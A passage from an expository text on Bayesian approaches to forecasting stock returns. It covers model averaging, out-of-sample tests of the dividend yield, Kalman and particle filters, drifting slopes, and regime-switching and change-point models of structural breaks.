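A much vaguer prior reverses the conclusion. When the investor allows for almost any R², the Bayes factor drops to about 0.01, and a 50% prior probability of predictability falls to 1%. Most of the prior probability then lies on very large slopes that fit the data badly, which lowers the model's average fit. Statisticians call this Bartlett's paradox. Using early data to set the prior does not solve the problem. When Wachter and Warusawitharana formed the prior from the first two years of data, the final probability of predictability was about 10%. It was above 50% with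 the first four years and close to 30% with the first ten.

The investor does not have to choose between the models. Suppose that the regression has a probability of 60% and forecasts an excess return of −4% for the coming year, while the constant model has 40% and forecasts 5%. The combined forecast is −0.4%. This is Bayesian model averaging, and it extends to any number of predictors:

forecast = Σ P(model k | data) × forecast from model k

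Each predictor can be in or out of a regression, so 14 predictors give 16,384 possible regressions.

Avramov (2002), in *Stock return predictability and model uncertainty*, found that averaged forecasts did better out of sample than forecasts from a single regression chosen by standard selection criteria. Uncertainty about which regression to use also mattered more to investors than uncertainty about the slopes within it. Cremers (2002), in *Stock Return Predictability*, compared a sceptic with an investor confident in predictability, and found that the data generally moved both towards believing that returns are predictable.

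Wachter and Warusawitharana point out that both studies treat the predictors as fixed, or their shocks as unrelated to returns. These assumptions are far from true of the dividend yield, so the studies leave out part of the problem with the slope. Averaging also offers little protection when every regression in the set assumes that the relationship stays the same over time.

### The 1990s

Barberis's regression forecasts a negative excess return when the dividend yield is below about 2.8%. The yield on US stocks fell below that level in the mid-1990s and reached record lows of not much above 1% by early 2000. At a yield of 1.2%, the forecast excess return is −0.8% a month, or nearly −10% a year.

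The S&P 500 returned more than 20% in every year from 1995 to 1999, then lost money in each of the next three years. Even after those losses, a dollar kept in the index from the start of 1995, with dividends reinvested, was worth about $2.20 at the end of 2002. A dollar moved into Treasury bills at the start of 1995 was worth roughly $1.40.

The statistical evidence weakened too. Pastor and Stambaugh (2007), in *Predictive Systems*, ran the regression on quarterly data from 1952 to 2003 and then on two parts of that period. In the earlier part, a relationship as strong as the one they found would have appeared by chance only 1.4% of the time, compared with 41% in the later part.

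Pastor and Stambaugh also asked how an investor in January 2000 should have read the boom. In the constant-average model, high past returns can only raise the forecast. But if investors had come to accept lower future returns, they would have bid prices up, and the boom would be a sign of poor returns to come. The right reading depends on how much of the surprise in returns comes from changes in expected returns. If the share is 72%, a figure that Pastor and Stambaugh base on earlier estimates, the forecast gives negative weight to returns from the most recent decade and positive weight to those from the previous four decades. Investors cannot determine this share from prices alone, so two investors with different priors could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same boom.

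### The tests of Goyal and Welch

Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch published the best-known test of these regressions in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008). They took the variables that other researchers had proposed, re-estimated each regression as time passed, and compared its forecasts with the historical average. In yearly data from 1872 to 2005, the dividend-price ratio had an R² of about 0.5% within the sample and about −2% out of sample. A regression on all their main predictors at once had an out-of-sample R² below −100%, so its squared errors were more than twice those of the historical average. Goyal and Welch concluded that most of the models had predicted poorly for 30 years and would not have helped an investor time the market.

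Newer predictors have done little better. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2024), by Goyal, Welch and Athanasse Zafirov, extended the data to the end of 2021 and added 29 variables from 26 later papers. Over a third of the new variables were no longer significant even within the sample, and half of the rest performed poorly out of sample. A few still did reasonably well, but among 46 old and new variables some would look good by luck.

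Campbell and Thompson replied to the original tests by adding economically sensible limits to the regressions. They set the estimated slope to zero if it had the wrong sign and replaced any negative forecast of the excess return with zero. With these limits, many of the same regressions beat the historical average. Wachter and Warusawitharana note that a Bayesian could impose such limits by giving the excluded values a prior probability of zero, as Merton did for the average return. In early 2000, the second limit would have raised the forecast of −0.8% a month to zero. That would have reduced the error, but an investor who expected no excess return would still have held no stocks.

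*The Dog That Did Not Bark*, by Cochrane, defends predictability using dividend growth. The large changes in dividend yields must come from changes in expected returns, expected dividend growth, or both. If returns are unpredictable, the yield should forecast dividend growth, and it does not. In Cochrane's tests, if returns were unpredictable, dividend growth would appear this hard to forecast only 1% to 2% of the time, while a return regression as strong as the observed one would occur about 20% of the time. Cochrane also showed that out-of-sample R² is poor even when all the variation in the yield comes from changing expected returns, because investors have too little data to estimate the slope well. Goyal and Welch's tests are therefore stronger evidence about what investors could have earned than about whether expected returns change.

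### Did the normal yield change?

Martin Lettau and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh offered another explanation in *Reconciling the Return Predictability Evidence* (2008). The regression compares today's yield with a fixed long-run average, but that average may have shifted. In a simple valuation model, the long-run average yield equals the return investors require minus the growth rate of dividends. A lasting fall in the required return or a lasting rise in dividend growth would therefore lower the average.

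Suppose that the normal yield fell from 3.75% to 2%, and that today's yield is 1.5%. Barberis's regression treats stocks as extremely expensive and forecasts −0.7% a month. Measured from the new normal, the yield is only half a point low, and the same slope gives a forecast of about +0.2%. (This assumes that the average return stayed the same. If the normal yield fell because investors required less, the average return should be lower too.)

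Using yearly data from 1927 to 2004, Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh found strong evidence of shifts in the average dividend yield. A single shift fit best in the early 1990s, and two shifts fit best in 1954 and 1994. When they measured the yield relative to its average in each period between shifts, it predicted returns significantly, and the slope was stable over time.

That result relies on each period's average yield, which an investor at the time does not know. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh found that the main obstacle in real time was estimating the size of a shift in the average, more than its date. The size is hard to estimate because the yield returns to its average slowly. If it moves around its new average as it did in Barberis's data, an estimate of that average from five years of observations has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. With a slope of 0.51, this error alone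 makes the return forecast uncertain by about 4 percentage points a year, compared with an average excess return of about 6% in those data.

An investor who rules out a shift in the average dividend yield can become more confident that the yield predicts returns just as its forecasts fail. Wachter and Warusawitharana calculated the probability of predictability year by year and found that it was almost 100% between 2000 and 2005. Their prior requires the yield to return eventually to a fixed average, so in their model the yield's long fall is the result of an unusual run of shocks. Such a run should make least squares underestimate the slope. The estimate was still positive, so in this model the true slope was almost certainly positive too.

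Under a simpler method, which takes the path of the yield as given, the probability instead fell substantially between 1998 and 2000. Wachter and Warusawitharana traced most of the difference to their assumption that the yield is stationary. They defend this assumption as standard in this research and criticize the simpler method for using future yields to form its prior. But their prior rules out a lasting change in the normal yield, so the near-certainty they found for 2000 to 2005 is not evidence against such a change.

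## Forecasting relations that drift, 2009 to 2014

A regression with a fixed slope gives a return from 1930 as much say about today's market as one from last year. An alternative is to let the average return, or the slope on the dividend yield, move a little every month. The forecaster then has to keep following a quantity that never stays still. Statisticians call this a state-space model. One of its equations describes how a hidden quantity, the state, moves, and the other describes how the state affects the data. The simplest version for returns has a drifting average:

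rₜ = μₜ + uₜ

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + wₜ

Here μₜ is the true average return in month t, uₜ is noise with variance σ², and wₜ is the drift, with a much smaller variance σ_w².

### One step of the Kalman filter

If both shocks are normal, the Kalman filter applies Bayes' rule exactly. It updates only two numbers each month, the estimate of μ and the variance P of the error in that estimate. Suppose returns have a volatility of 5% a month, about 17% a year, and the estimate of μ is 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so that P is 1.

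The forecast for the month is then 0.5%. Its variance is P + σ², or 26, because the forecaster is unsure of the average as well as the noise. Now the index loses 9.5%, which is 10 points worse than the forecast. The Kalman gain is the fraction of this error by which the filter revises its estimate:

K = P / (P + σ²) = 1/26 ≈ 0.038

The estimate falls by 0.38 points, to about 0.1% a month, and the variance of the belief falls to (1 − K)P, or 0.96. This is the ordinary update for an unknown average. Before the next month, the filter also adds the drift variance, because the average may have moved. A drift with a standard deviation of 0.2 points a month adds 0.04, which brings P back to 1.

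Without drift, P would keep shrinking, and after 50 years even a crash would hardly change the estimate. With drift, P settles where each return removes as much variance as the drift adds, so K × P = σ_w². The definition of the gain also means that P = σ²K / (1 − K). Substituting this and writing q for σ_w²/σ² gives

K² + qK − q = 0

and the positive root is

K = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

The table compares two values of q, again with a monthly volatility of 5%.

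| | q = 0.01 | q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| Months until half of an error in the estimate is gone | 7 | 69 |
| Revision after a return 10 points below the forecast | −0.95 points a month | −0.10 points a month |
| Standard deviation of one year's drift, as an annual return | 21 points | 2 points |

After the same bad month, a forecaster who had expected 6% a year would now expect about −5% with the higher q and 4.8% with the lower one. The assumed q is a prior about how fast the market changes. It is hard to check against returns, because at a q of 0.0001 the uncertainty about the average adds only 1% to the variance of the forecast error. The filter also can't correct a bad q by itself, because returns don't affect P or K. *Mislearning of Factor Risk Premia under Structural Breaks* (2026) models investors who assume too little drift and so adjust too slowly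 after a break.

The right q also depends on how often prices are recorded. Splitting a month into 21 trading days divides q by 21², so a monthly q of 0.0001 becomes a daily q of about 0.0000002. The daily gain is then about 0.0005, and an error still takes 69 months to shrink by half. Using the monthly q with daily data would mean assuming a far more changeable market.

Current trading systems still use this step. *CAST* (2026) describes one that filters closing prices. It estimates several hidden quantities for each asset, so its gain is a list of fractions instead of a single fraction. A filter on prices needs a much higher gain than a filter on returns, because most of a price change lasts, while most of a surprise in returns does not.

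### When a price fall raises the forecast

In the simple model a bad month always lowers the forecast, because noise and drift are unrelated. Pastor and Stambaugh's argument about the boom of the 1990s also works in reverse, so a price fall can be a sign of higher returns to come. They built it into a state-space model for quarterly returns, in which the average return also tends back to a long-run level, keeping a fraction φ of any gap from one quarter to the next. The gain becomes

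K = (φP + σ_uw) / (P + σ²)

where σ_uw is the covariance of the surprise in returns with the change in expected returns. If it is negative enough, so is the gain.

Pastor and Stambaugh worked through a case in which φ is 0.9 and the true expected return explains 5% of the variance of returns. With no correlation between the two shocks, the gain is about 0.04. At a correlation of −0.85 it is about −0.04, so a quarterly return 10 points below the forecast raises the next forecast by 0.4 points. At −0.47 the two effects cancel, and an investor who knows the long-run average should ignore every return. The earlier estimates they collected put the correlation between about −0.45 and −0.95, so most imply a negative gain, but its size is very uncertain.

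The same prior can decide whether a predictor looks useful. Pastor and Stambaugh tested the 30-year Treasury yield relative to its average over the past year, with the sign reversed. It was highly significant in an ordinary regression on data from 1952 to 2003. Under a vague prior, its most likely correlation with the true expected return, given past data, was 0.9. The correlation fell to 0.2 under a prior belief that changes in expected returns push prices in the opposite direction and explain at least half of the variance of unexpected returns.

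### Drifting slopes and forgetting factors

A slope can drift in the same way as an average. With one predictor x, such as the dividend yield, measured from its own average, the gain for the slope is xP / (x²P + σ²). When the dividend yield is close to its average, x is near zero, so the return barely changes the estimate of the slope.

With many predictors, the forecaster has to choose a drift variance for every slope and a covariance for every pair, which is difficult. *Dynamic Model Averaging for Practitioners in Economics and Finance* (2016) replaces these choices with a forgetting factor δ, a number between zero and one. Each month, the filter divides the variance of the forecaster's belief by δ instead of adding a drift variance. For a drifting average, the steady gain is then 1 − δ, so a δ of 0.905 gives the same steady gain as a q of 0.01, and a δ of 0.99 the same as a q of 0.0001.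 However, the method assumes that a slope moves most when the forecaster knows least about it, and there is no economic reason why it should.

Machine-learning researchers will recognize the drifting slope in another form. Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *Time-Varying Parameters as Ridge Regressions*, showed that it is a ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large squared coefficients to the usual squared error. For one predictor, the quantity to minimize is

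Σ(rₜ − xₜβₜ)² + λ Σ(βₜ − βₜ₋₁)²

so the penalty falls on changes in the slope. The weight λ equals the noise variance divided by the drift variance, which is 1/q. A q of 0.01 means a λ of 100, and a q of 0.0001 a λ of 10,000. Goulet Coulombe chose λ by cross-validation, that is, by fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest. This replaces a guess about q with an estimate, but a stock forecaster has to run it on past data only. The ridge solution also uses later returns to estimate earlier slopes, and only the last slope in the sample matches the Kalman filter's.

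Vansteenberghe's lecture notes *Quantitative methods in finance* (2026) treat all such methods as ways of weighting past observations. A steady-state Kalman filter gives a return from s months ago the weight K(1 − K)ˢ, which falls gradually as s increases. A rolling window gives full weight to the last five or ten years and none to anything earlier.

### Particle filters and changing volatility

The Kalman filter needs a known noise variance, but the volatility of stock returns changes and nobody observes it directly. A common model lets the logarithm of the variance drift around a long-run level. The posterior is then no longer normal, so a mean and variance can't fully describe it, and researchers approximate it with a particle filter.

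A particle is one complete guess at everything unknown, including today's volatility, the slope and the model's fixed parameters. Suppose a filter has 1,000 particles, 900 with a monthly volatility of 3% and 100 with 8%, and the index then falls 10% in a month. This return is about 44 times as likely under a volatility of 8% as under 3%. The filter weights each particle by that likelihood and draws 1,000 new ones in proportion to the weights, so about 830 of them now have the higher volatility. It then changes each particle's volatility by a random step before processing the next return.

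The usual alternative to a particle filter is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which simulates the posterior again from the whole history every month. This takes far longer but is more robust. Repeated copying can also leave a particle filter with too few distinct guesses.

Changing volatility affects what an investor learns about average returns. The part of the log-likelihood that depends on the forecast is

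−½ × (return − forecast)² / V

where V is the variance in that month. The same forecast error counts for about seven times as much at a volatility of 3% as at 8%. In terms of the Kalman gain, with P equal to 1, the investor should revise the average by 10% of the error in the calm month and by only 1.5% in the turbulent one. A model with constant volatility uses the same fraction in both, so it learns too little from quiet years and too much from crashes.

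### A test on eighty years of monthly returns

Johannes, Korteweg and Polson (2014), in *Sequential Learning, Predictability, and Optimal Portfolio Returns*, tested how much each of these refinements is worth to an investor. They used monthly excess returns on the US stock market from 1927 to 2007 and set the priors from the first years of data. Every month the investor updated all beliefs and then divided the portfolio between stocks and a safe asset. The share in stocks could range from −200% to +300%.

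The tests used two predictors, the ordinary dividend yield and the net payout yield. The net payout yield counts dividends plus what companies spend buying back their shares, minus what they raise by issuing new ones. Boudoukh and colleagues proposed it in 2007, after buybacks had become a common way to pay shareholders.

The table gives results for an investor with a risk aversion of four who looks one month ahead. The certainty equivalents include the return on the safe asset but not trading costs. Models with a constant average use no predictor, so their certainty equivalents are the same in both columns.

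| Model | Certainty equivalent, dividend yield | Certainty equivalent, net payout yield | Monthly Sharpe ratio, net payout yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant average, constant volatility | 4.77% | 4.77% | 0.089 |
| Least squares, taken as exact | −8.60% | 1.44% | 0.011 |
| Least squares on the last ten years | −19.68% | −14.85% | 0.118 |
| Bayesian regression, constant volatility | −7.04% | 3.03% | 0.045 |
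| Drifting slope, constant volatility | −7.64% | 0.77% | 0.044 |
| Constant average, changing volatility | 5.52% | 5.52% | 0.132 |
| Bayesian regression, changing volatility | 6.43% | 6.85% | 0.155 |
| Drifting slope, changing volatility | 6.56% | 6.23% | 0.144 |

Bayesian updating with constant volatility brought no significant gain. With the dividend yield as the predictor, it did far worse than ignoring the yield, much as Goyal and Welch had found with ordinary regressions. The investor averaged over uncertain slopes but held large positions in months that were much more volatile than the model allowed for, and a few huge losses ruined the investor's performance. At horizons of one and two years, however, the net payout yield produced significantly higher Sharpe ratios even with constant volatility, but certainty equivalents did not improve significantly because they give more weight to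 extreme losses.

Johannes and colleagues got their best one-month result with the net payout yield by combining that predictor with changing volatility. The combination raised the certainty equivalent from 4.77% to 6.85% and the monthly Sharpe ratio from 0.089 to 0.155. To test whether these gains were due to luck, they simulated 500 histories with unpredictable returns and ran the whole procedure on each, which took almost six weeks on a computing cluster. Both improvements were significant at the 5% level, and remained so against simulated histories in which volatility changed but the average return did not.

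When the investor used the same model but treated its estimates as exact instead of averaging over their uncertainty, the certainty equivalent fell from 6.85% to 4.44%, below that of an investor who expected no predictability. This is good evidence for the Bayesian treatment of uncertainty, provided that the model describes volatility reasonably well.

Changing volatility alone raised the certainty equivalent to 5.52%, which was not a significant gain. The lack of a significant gain may owe much to the period, since an earlier study, Johannes, Polson and Stroud (2002), *Sequential Optimal Portfolio Performance*, had found that volatility timing on the S&P 500 gained 3.26 points a year between 1980 and 2000. The 2002 study also tested an expected return that drifts without any predictor, as in the model at the start of this section, but with a pull back to its average. This strategy had a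 yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.31, against 0.49 for holding the market. It would have done about as well as volatility timing only if investors had known the full-sample parameters in advance instead of having to estimate them.

Drifting slopes did not help in the 2014 tests either. A drifting slope on the net payout yield lowered the certainty equivalent at every horizon when volatility could change. A drifting slope on the dividend yield did slightly better at one month and clearly worse at one and two years. Yet for the net payout yield, the model with a drifting slope and changing volatility had the highest likelihood of all. A model can assign higher probability to the data and still produce a worse portfolio, because the extra uncertainty in estimating the drift hurts the investor more than the better fit helps.

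The best result relies partly on hindsight, because an investor in 1950 had no reason to choose a predictor that researchers proposed in 2007. With the ordinary dividend yield, an obvious choice much earlier, the gain was still about 1.7 points a year.

### The case for drifting slopes

Dangl and Halling (2012), in *Predictive regressions with time-varying coefficients*, took a much more favourable view of drift. They forecast monthly S&P 500 returns from May 1937 to December 2002 with 13 predictors, which together with a constant give 16,383 possible regressions. They ran each regression with forgetting factors of 0.96, 0.98 and 1, where 1 means a fixed slope. They gave all 49,149 resulting models the same initial probability and combined the forecasts by Bayesian model averaging.

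Models with a factor of 0.98 consistently held over 80% of the probability. For a drifting average, that factor would halve an error in about 34 months. Fixed slopes lost support from 1955 and had almost none by 1974. The investor uses past forecasts to choose among several speeds of change instead of assuming one, although the prior still determines which speeds are considered.

The next table shows the yearly gain in certainty equivalent compared with that of an investor who used the historical average. Risk aversion is three and the share in stocks is between zero and 150%.

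| Test begins in | Drifting slopes allowed | Fixed slopes only |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 2.6 points | −2.0 points |
| 1965 | 5.8 points | 0.2 points |
| 1976 | 4.8 points | −1.9 points |
| 1988 | 1.8 points | −5.8 points |

The gains from 1988 onward and in economic expansions were not significant. The gain in expansions was 1.6 points a year, compared with 25 points in recessions. Recessions made up only 123 of the 788 months, so the evidence comes from a small number of episodes. The evidence also depends heavily on one predictor, the price of stocks that move a lot with the market relative to the price of stocks that move little. This was the only variable that produced a gain in all four periods on its own. When its data ended, the accumulated statistical advantage of drifting slopes disappeared.

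Dangl and Halling assumed constant volatility, the same assumption that ruined the portfolios in the study by Johannes and colleagues. Dangl and Halling's portfolios probably avoided this partly because their positions were limited. An investor who can't bet against the market or borrow more than half of the portfolio's value loses much less from an overconfident forecast. The studies also differ in how the slopes move. In Dangl and Halling's model, the slopes follow a random walk, so a change lasts until another one offsets it. In Johannes and colleagues' model, the slope tends to return to a fixed average, and the prior is that about 95% of any gap remains after a month.

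The results depend heavily on this choice. In a longer sample, from 1927 to 2008, Dangl and Halling's model with random-walk slopes gained 4.6 points a year from 1947 onwards. When each slope instead lost 1% of its value every month, the gain became a loss of 0.8 points. Few investors could have had a firm belief beforehand about whether that monthly decline should be 1% or zero.

Dangl and Halling also ran a plain least-squares regression on all the predictors, using only the last 60 months. Its forecasts had larger squared errors than the historical average, but an investor who traded on them within the same limits would have gained 4.3 points a year, nearly as much as with the Bayesian model. Most of the gain over that period may therefore have come from discarding old data, which does not require Bayesian updating.

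## Models of sudden breaks, 2011 to 2021

Discarding old data makes most sense if the market changed abruptly, on a date the forecaster can find. Models of sudden breaks keep the parameters fixed, often for years, and then let them jump, whereas a model with drifting slopes spreads every change over many months. Most research on sudden breaks builds on two older tools, only one of which allows past conditions to return.

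### Do old regimes return?

In James Hamilton's 1989 switching model, the market moves among a few states with fixed probabilities, as in the earlier example of a calm and a turbulent market. Each state can have its own average return and volatility.

Siddhartha Chib's change-point model of 1998 numbers the regimes in order of time. From regime k, the market can only stay or move forward:

P(k → k) = p

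P(k → k + 1) = 1 − p

The process can never return to an earlier regime, and the parameters of each new regime are drawn independently from the prior. In both models, a regime with probability p of continuing from one period to the next lasts 1/(1 − p) periods on average.

Hamilton's model assumes that history repeats, because it estimates each state's average and volatility from all the past periods the market spent in that state. If the assumption is right, the forecaster already has a useful estimate of a new crash's volatility on its first bad day.

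Guidolin and Timmermann (2005), in *Strategic Asset Allocation and Consumption Decisions under Multivariate Regime Switching*, fitted four recurring states to monthly returns on small US stocks, large US stocks and ten-year Treasury bonds from 1954 to 1999. They called the states crash, slow growth, bull and recovery. The crash state lasts two months on average, so each month it has about an even chance of ending. An investor who believes that a crash has begun should therefore hold few stocks for the next month but more over a longer horizon, by which time the market has probably moved to a better state. In the bull state, the investor should hold more stocks for the next month than over a longer horizon, because conditions can hardly improve. In an out-of-sample test on data from 2000 to 2003, models with regimes generally gave investors the highest average utility, although four years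 is a short test for a model with four states.

If the market enters unprecedented conditions, Hamilton's model can only describe them as a mixture of its existing states. Chib's model, by contrast, makes no use of data from an earlier calm decade, even if the same calm conditions return. It also requires the number of breaks to be set in advance, so researchers fit it with zero, one, two or more breaks and compare the probability that each version gives to the data.

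### Updating the time since the last break

A trader can't refit a whole series of models every evening. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave a daily update for the change-point model. The unknown quantity is the run length ℓ, the number of days since the last break. Each evening the forecaster has a probability w(ℓ) for every possible run length and updates them all with the day's return:

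1. For each ℓ, calculate f(ℓ), the likelihood of today's return given only the ℓ returns since the supposed break.
2. If the run continues, its new weight is w(ℓ) × f(ℓ) × (1 − H), where H is the chance of a break on any one day.
3. If the run ends, its weight passes to a run length of zero. That new weight is the sum of w(ℓ) × f(ℓ) × H over all ℓ.
4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to one.

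The forecast for the next day averages the forecasts for every run length, using the new weights. With a constant H, step 3 assigns probability H to a run length of zero, whatever today's return was. Evidence for a break appears only on the following days, if short runs explain the returns better than long ones.

Adams and MacKay applied the method to daily returns on the Dow Jones Industrial Average from July 1972 to June 1975. They fixed the average return at zero and let only the volatility jump. They set H to 1/250, or roughly one break a year, and used a vague prior for the volatility of each new regime. Before any data arrive after a break, that prior implies a Student-t forecast with two degrees of freedom and a scale of 1% a day.

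Suppose a long calm period has established a volatility of 1% a day, and the index then moves 3% on three days in a row. The table gives the probability that a break occurred just before or during these moves, for Adams and MacKay's H and for a rate of one break a decade.

| | One break a year expected | One break a decade expected |
|---|---|---|
| After the first 3% move | 2% | 0.2% |
| After the second | 26% | 3% |
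| After the third | 84% | 34% |

After a single large move, an outlier in the old regime is still much more likely than a new regime. Two more such moves are hard to explain as outliers. But the forecaster has to choose H, and after three days that choice still determines whether a break is probable.

The study of the Dow demonstrates the method but does not test it, because Adams and MacKay did not compare their forecasts with those of another model. They only marked three events on a chart of the results (a conviction in the Watergate affair, the start of the oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation). The method is still in use, and *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) restates it as "runlength with prior reset". The list of possible run lengths grows by one every day, so Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely ones once their combined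 probability is below about 1 in 10,000.

### How long it takes to notice a break

The time needed to detect a break depends mostly on what has changed. Suppose breaks come once a decade on average, or once in 2,520 trading days. The prior odds of a break on a particular day are then 1 to 2,519, with a natural logarithm of −7.8. Each later return adds the logarithm of the ratio between its likelihood after a break and its likelihood without one. The break becomes as likely as not when these logarithms sum to 7.8.

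If the average return changes by Δ a year and the volatility σ stays the same, the expected addition is

Δ² / (2σ²) per year

If the average stays the same and volatility is multiplied by c, it is

(c² − 1)/2 − ln c per day

With a volatility of 16% a year before the break, three kinds of break give very different results:

| What changes | Expected addition | Time to reach 7.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average return falls by 5 points a year | 0.05 a year | 160 years |
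| Average return falls by 20 points a year | 0.78 a year | 10 years |
| Daily volatility doubles | 0.81 a day | 10 trading days |

A fall of 20 percentage points would turn an average excess return of 6% a year into a loss of 14%. Even a fall that large takes roughly ten years to establish, and daily prices don't shorten the wait, for the reason Merton gave.

The calculation is rough because it considers a break on only one particular day. The forecaster does not know the date, and an investor mainly wants to know whether the average has fallen at all. Breaks on neighbouring dates would explain the returns almost equally well, and adding up their probabilities shortens the wait. For the 20-point fall, the probability that a break has happened at some point would typically reach 95% after about five years. That still assumes that the investor knows how large the fall would be, and not knowing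 lengthens the wait. For the doubling of volatility, these corrections change the wait by only a few days.

Finding the date is only half of the problem. After a break the investor can keep using the old average, which is now wrong by Δ, or start again with the returns since the break, whose average has a standard error of σ/√t after t years. If the old average was well estimated, starting again gives the smaller expected squared error only when

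t > σ² / Δ²

After a fall of 5 points, an investor who knew the exact date of the break would still do better with the outdated average for about ten years. After a fall of 20 points, the average of the new returns becomes the better choice in only eight months, but several years usually pass before the investor is confident that a break has occurred. An investor who waits for proof therefore acts late, while one who acts early has too few returns to estimate the new average. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh had met both problems when they tried to use shifts in the normal dividend yield to forecast returns. A good prior can improve on both averages by combining old and new data.

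### Breaks that have not happened yet

A long-term investor also has to think about the next break. Chib's model gives little help with this, because a vague prior for the next regime allows almost any average return.

Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2011), in *Predictability of stock returns and asset allocation under structural breaks*, used a prior that links the regimes. In simplified form, the slope in regime k is a draw from a distribution that all regimes share:

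βₖ ~ N(b, B)

The investor does not know b and B, and learns about them from the regimes so far. If past slopes were close together, B is probably small and the next break should not change the slope much. If they were far apart, the investor has to allow for a very different slope after the next break. The same applies to the other parameters.

Pettenuzzo and Timmermann used monthly US data from 1926 to 2005 and found several breaks in regressions of stock returns on the dividend yield and on a short-term interest rate. A moderately risk-averse investor who allowed for past and future breaks would put close to 100% in stocks at short horizons but only 10% at a five-year horizon. They estimated that ignoring breaks could cost investors with long horizons as much as several percentage points a year.

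The risk of future breaks matters more over longer horizons because an early break affects every year that follows. In a simplified example, suppose that volatility is 16% a year, that breaks come once a decade, and that each break replaces the average return with a new one drawn from a distribution centered on today's average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The risk of future breaks then adds only about 1% to the variance of next year's return, but about 25% to the variance over five years and 80% over ten.

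Past breaks matter too, because they leave less data on the current regime. If the last break was five years ago and the investor uses only the returns since then, uncertainty about the current average return adds as much variance to the total return over the next five years as ordinary market fluctuations do. This reverses Barberis's finding that long-term investors should hold more in stocks than short-term ones.

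The 10% applies to an investor who buys a portfolio and holds it unchanged for five years. An investor who can trade needs less caution in advance, though not much less if a fall in the average takes years to detect. The figure also depends on the shared distribution. Eighty years contain only a handful of regimes, too few to estimate the distribution's spread precisely, so the prior for b and B still strongly affects the estimate of how bad the next regime could be.

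### Finding breaks faster with thousands of stocks

If one index provides evidence of a break too slowly, a forecaster can look at many stocks at once. When a break hits 100 stocks on the same date and their remaining noise is independent, evidence for that date accumulates about 100 times as fast as it would for one typical stock. But stocks tend to move together, and a forecaster who treated their shared noise as independent would find breaks that never happened.

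In *Break Risk*, Smith and Timmermann (2020) applied this idea to monthly returns on 24,743 US stocks from July 1926 to December 2015. Their model gives each stock its own average, slope and volatility, but assumes that breaks occur on the same dates for all stocks. To deal with shared noise, the model includes the market return, which reduced the average correlation between the stocks' unexplained returns from 0.82 to 0.16.

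Under the prior, breaks occur about once a decade. The prior also uses Wachter and Warusawitharana's sceptical prior on R² to keep each slope close to zero, and it makes very high Sharpe ratios unlikely. These restrictions matter most just after a break, when there are few returns for estimating the new slopes.

Smith and Timmermann used the market's dividend yield as the predictor and found eight breaks, in about 1929, 1934, 1940, 1948, 1969, 1998, 2002 and 2010. When they applied Chib's model to one stock at a time, they found no break for 82% of the stocks.

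The number of breaks found depends partly on the prior. When Smith and Timmermann expected a break only every 20 years, they found five instead of eight. The dates also vary among studies. Smith and Timmermann cite earlier studies that found breaks in 1962 and 1974 for regressions on the Treasury bill rate and in 1994 for the dividend yield. They link five of their own dates to crises, wars and new financial laws, such as the end of the Depression and the Glass-Steagall Act around 1934. These links are plausible but weak evidence, since few years between 1926 and 2015 are far from a crisis, a war or an important law.

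Smith and Timmermann re-estimated the model every month using only past data, to find out how fast an investor could have noticed the breaks. With four common predictors, the model first detected every break within three to eight months, whereas finding a change in the average of a single index takes years. The model also produced some false alarms, which an investor could have recognized only once more data failed to confirm them.

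The model may detect breaks quickly partly because it lets each stock's volatility jump on the same date as its slope, and changes in volatility can be detected much sooner than changes in averages. Detecting a break early is therefore not strong evidence that the relationship between the dividend yield and returns has changed.

### Did the forecasts improve?

Smith and Timmermann forecast each stock's return from July 1936 onwards and added up the forecasts to predict the market's return. With the dividend yield as the predictor, their model's monthly out-of-sample R² was more than 0.5 points higher than that of the historical average, the same model without breaks, a model that estimated breaks for one stock at a time, or a model with drifting slopes. Neither pooling the stocks nor allowing for breaks produced the same improvement alone.

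The gains were smaller against some other methods, and one of these did better:

| Market forecast used for comparison | Gain in monthly out-of-sample R² from the pooled break model |
|---|---|
| Model with recurring regimes | 0.52 points |
| Regression with Campbell and Thompson's limits | 0.34 points |
| Regression on the last five years | 0.30 points |
| Average of forecasts from four predictors | 0.16 points |
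| Average of forecasts from 14 predictors | −0.20 points |

A simple average of the forecasts from 14 ordinary regressions would thus have predicted the market better than the break model that used the dividend yield. Smith and Timmermann also averaged the forecasts from 14 break models, one for each predictor, but this beat the simple average of ordinary regressions by only 0.08 points. For the market as a whole, using more predictors helped more than allowing for breaks.

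The value to an investor was larger than these figures imply. Smith and Timmermann considered an investor with a risk aversion of three who chose among individual stocks every month, without borrowing or short selling. For 13 of the 14 predictors, the certainty equivalent was about two percentage points a year higher than with the historical average or the other three main alternatives. With the dividend yield, the gain over the historical average was 2.8 points. These gains are before trading costs, which could be substantial with monthly trading in individual stocks.

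The model's forecasts were still too low in the 1990s. From December 1990 to April 2000, it forecast an average excess return of 0.2% a month, while the historical average was 0.7% and the actual return was 0.6%. The model had lowered the slope on the dividend yield, but the low yield still led it to forecast poor returns. The low forecasts were useful in the crash that followed, when the market lost 1.4% a month relative to the safe asset between March 2000 and October 2002. Much of the model's long-run advantage over the historical average came from the last 15 years of the data.

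Adding predictors to a regression can produce more breaks, which leaves less data between breaks to estimate each slope. Smith and Timmermann found 12 breaks in a model with four predictors. When the dividend yield was the only predictor, its slope was stable from 1970 to 1997. In the larger model, breaks in the other relationships divided those years into four short regimes, each with its own estimate of that slope. The model's forecasts were significantly worse than the historical average for 58% of the stocks. The amount of new shares that companies issue was the only predictor that failed on its own. It also produced 12 breaks, many of them close together, and its slope kept changing sign.

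### Do breaks hit all stocks together?

The faster detection depends on the assumption that all stocks share the same break dates. The usual reason for assuming this, given by Bai (2010) in *Common breaks in means and in variances for panel data*, is that a credit crunch or debt crisis may affect every company's stock returns. This is a good argument for financial crises, but it is weaker for changes that mainly affect one industry, such as a change in telephone regulation.

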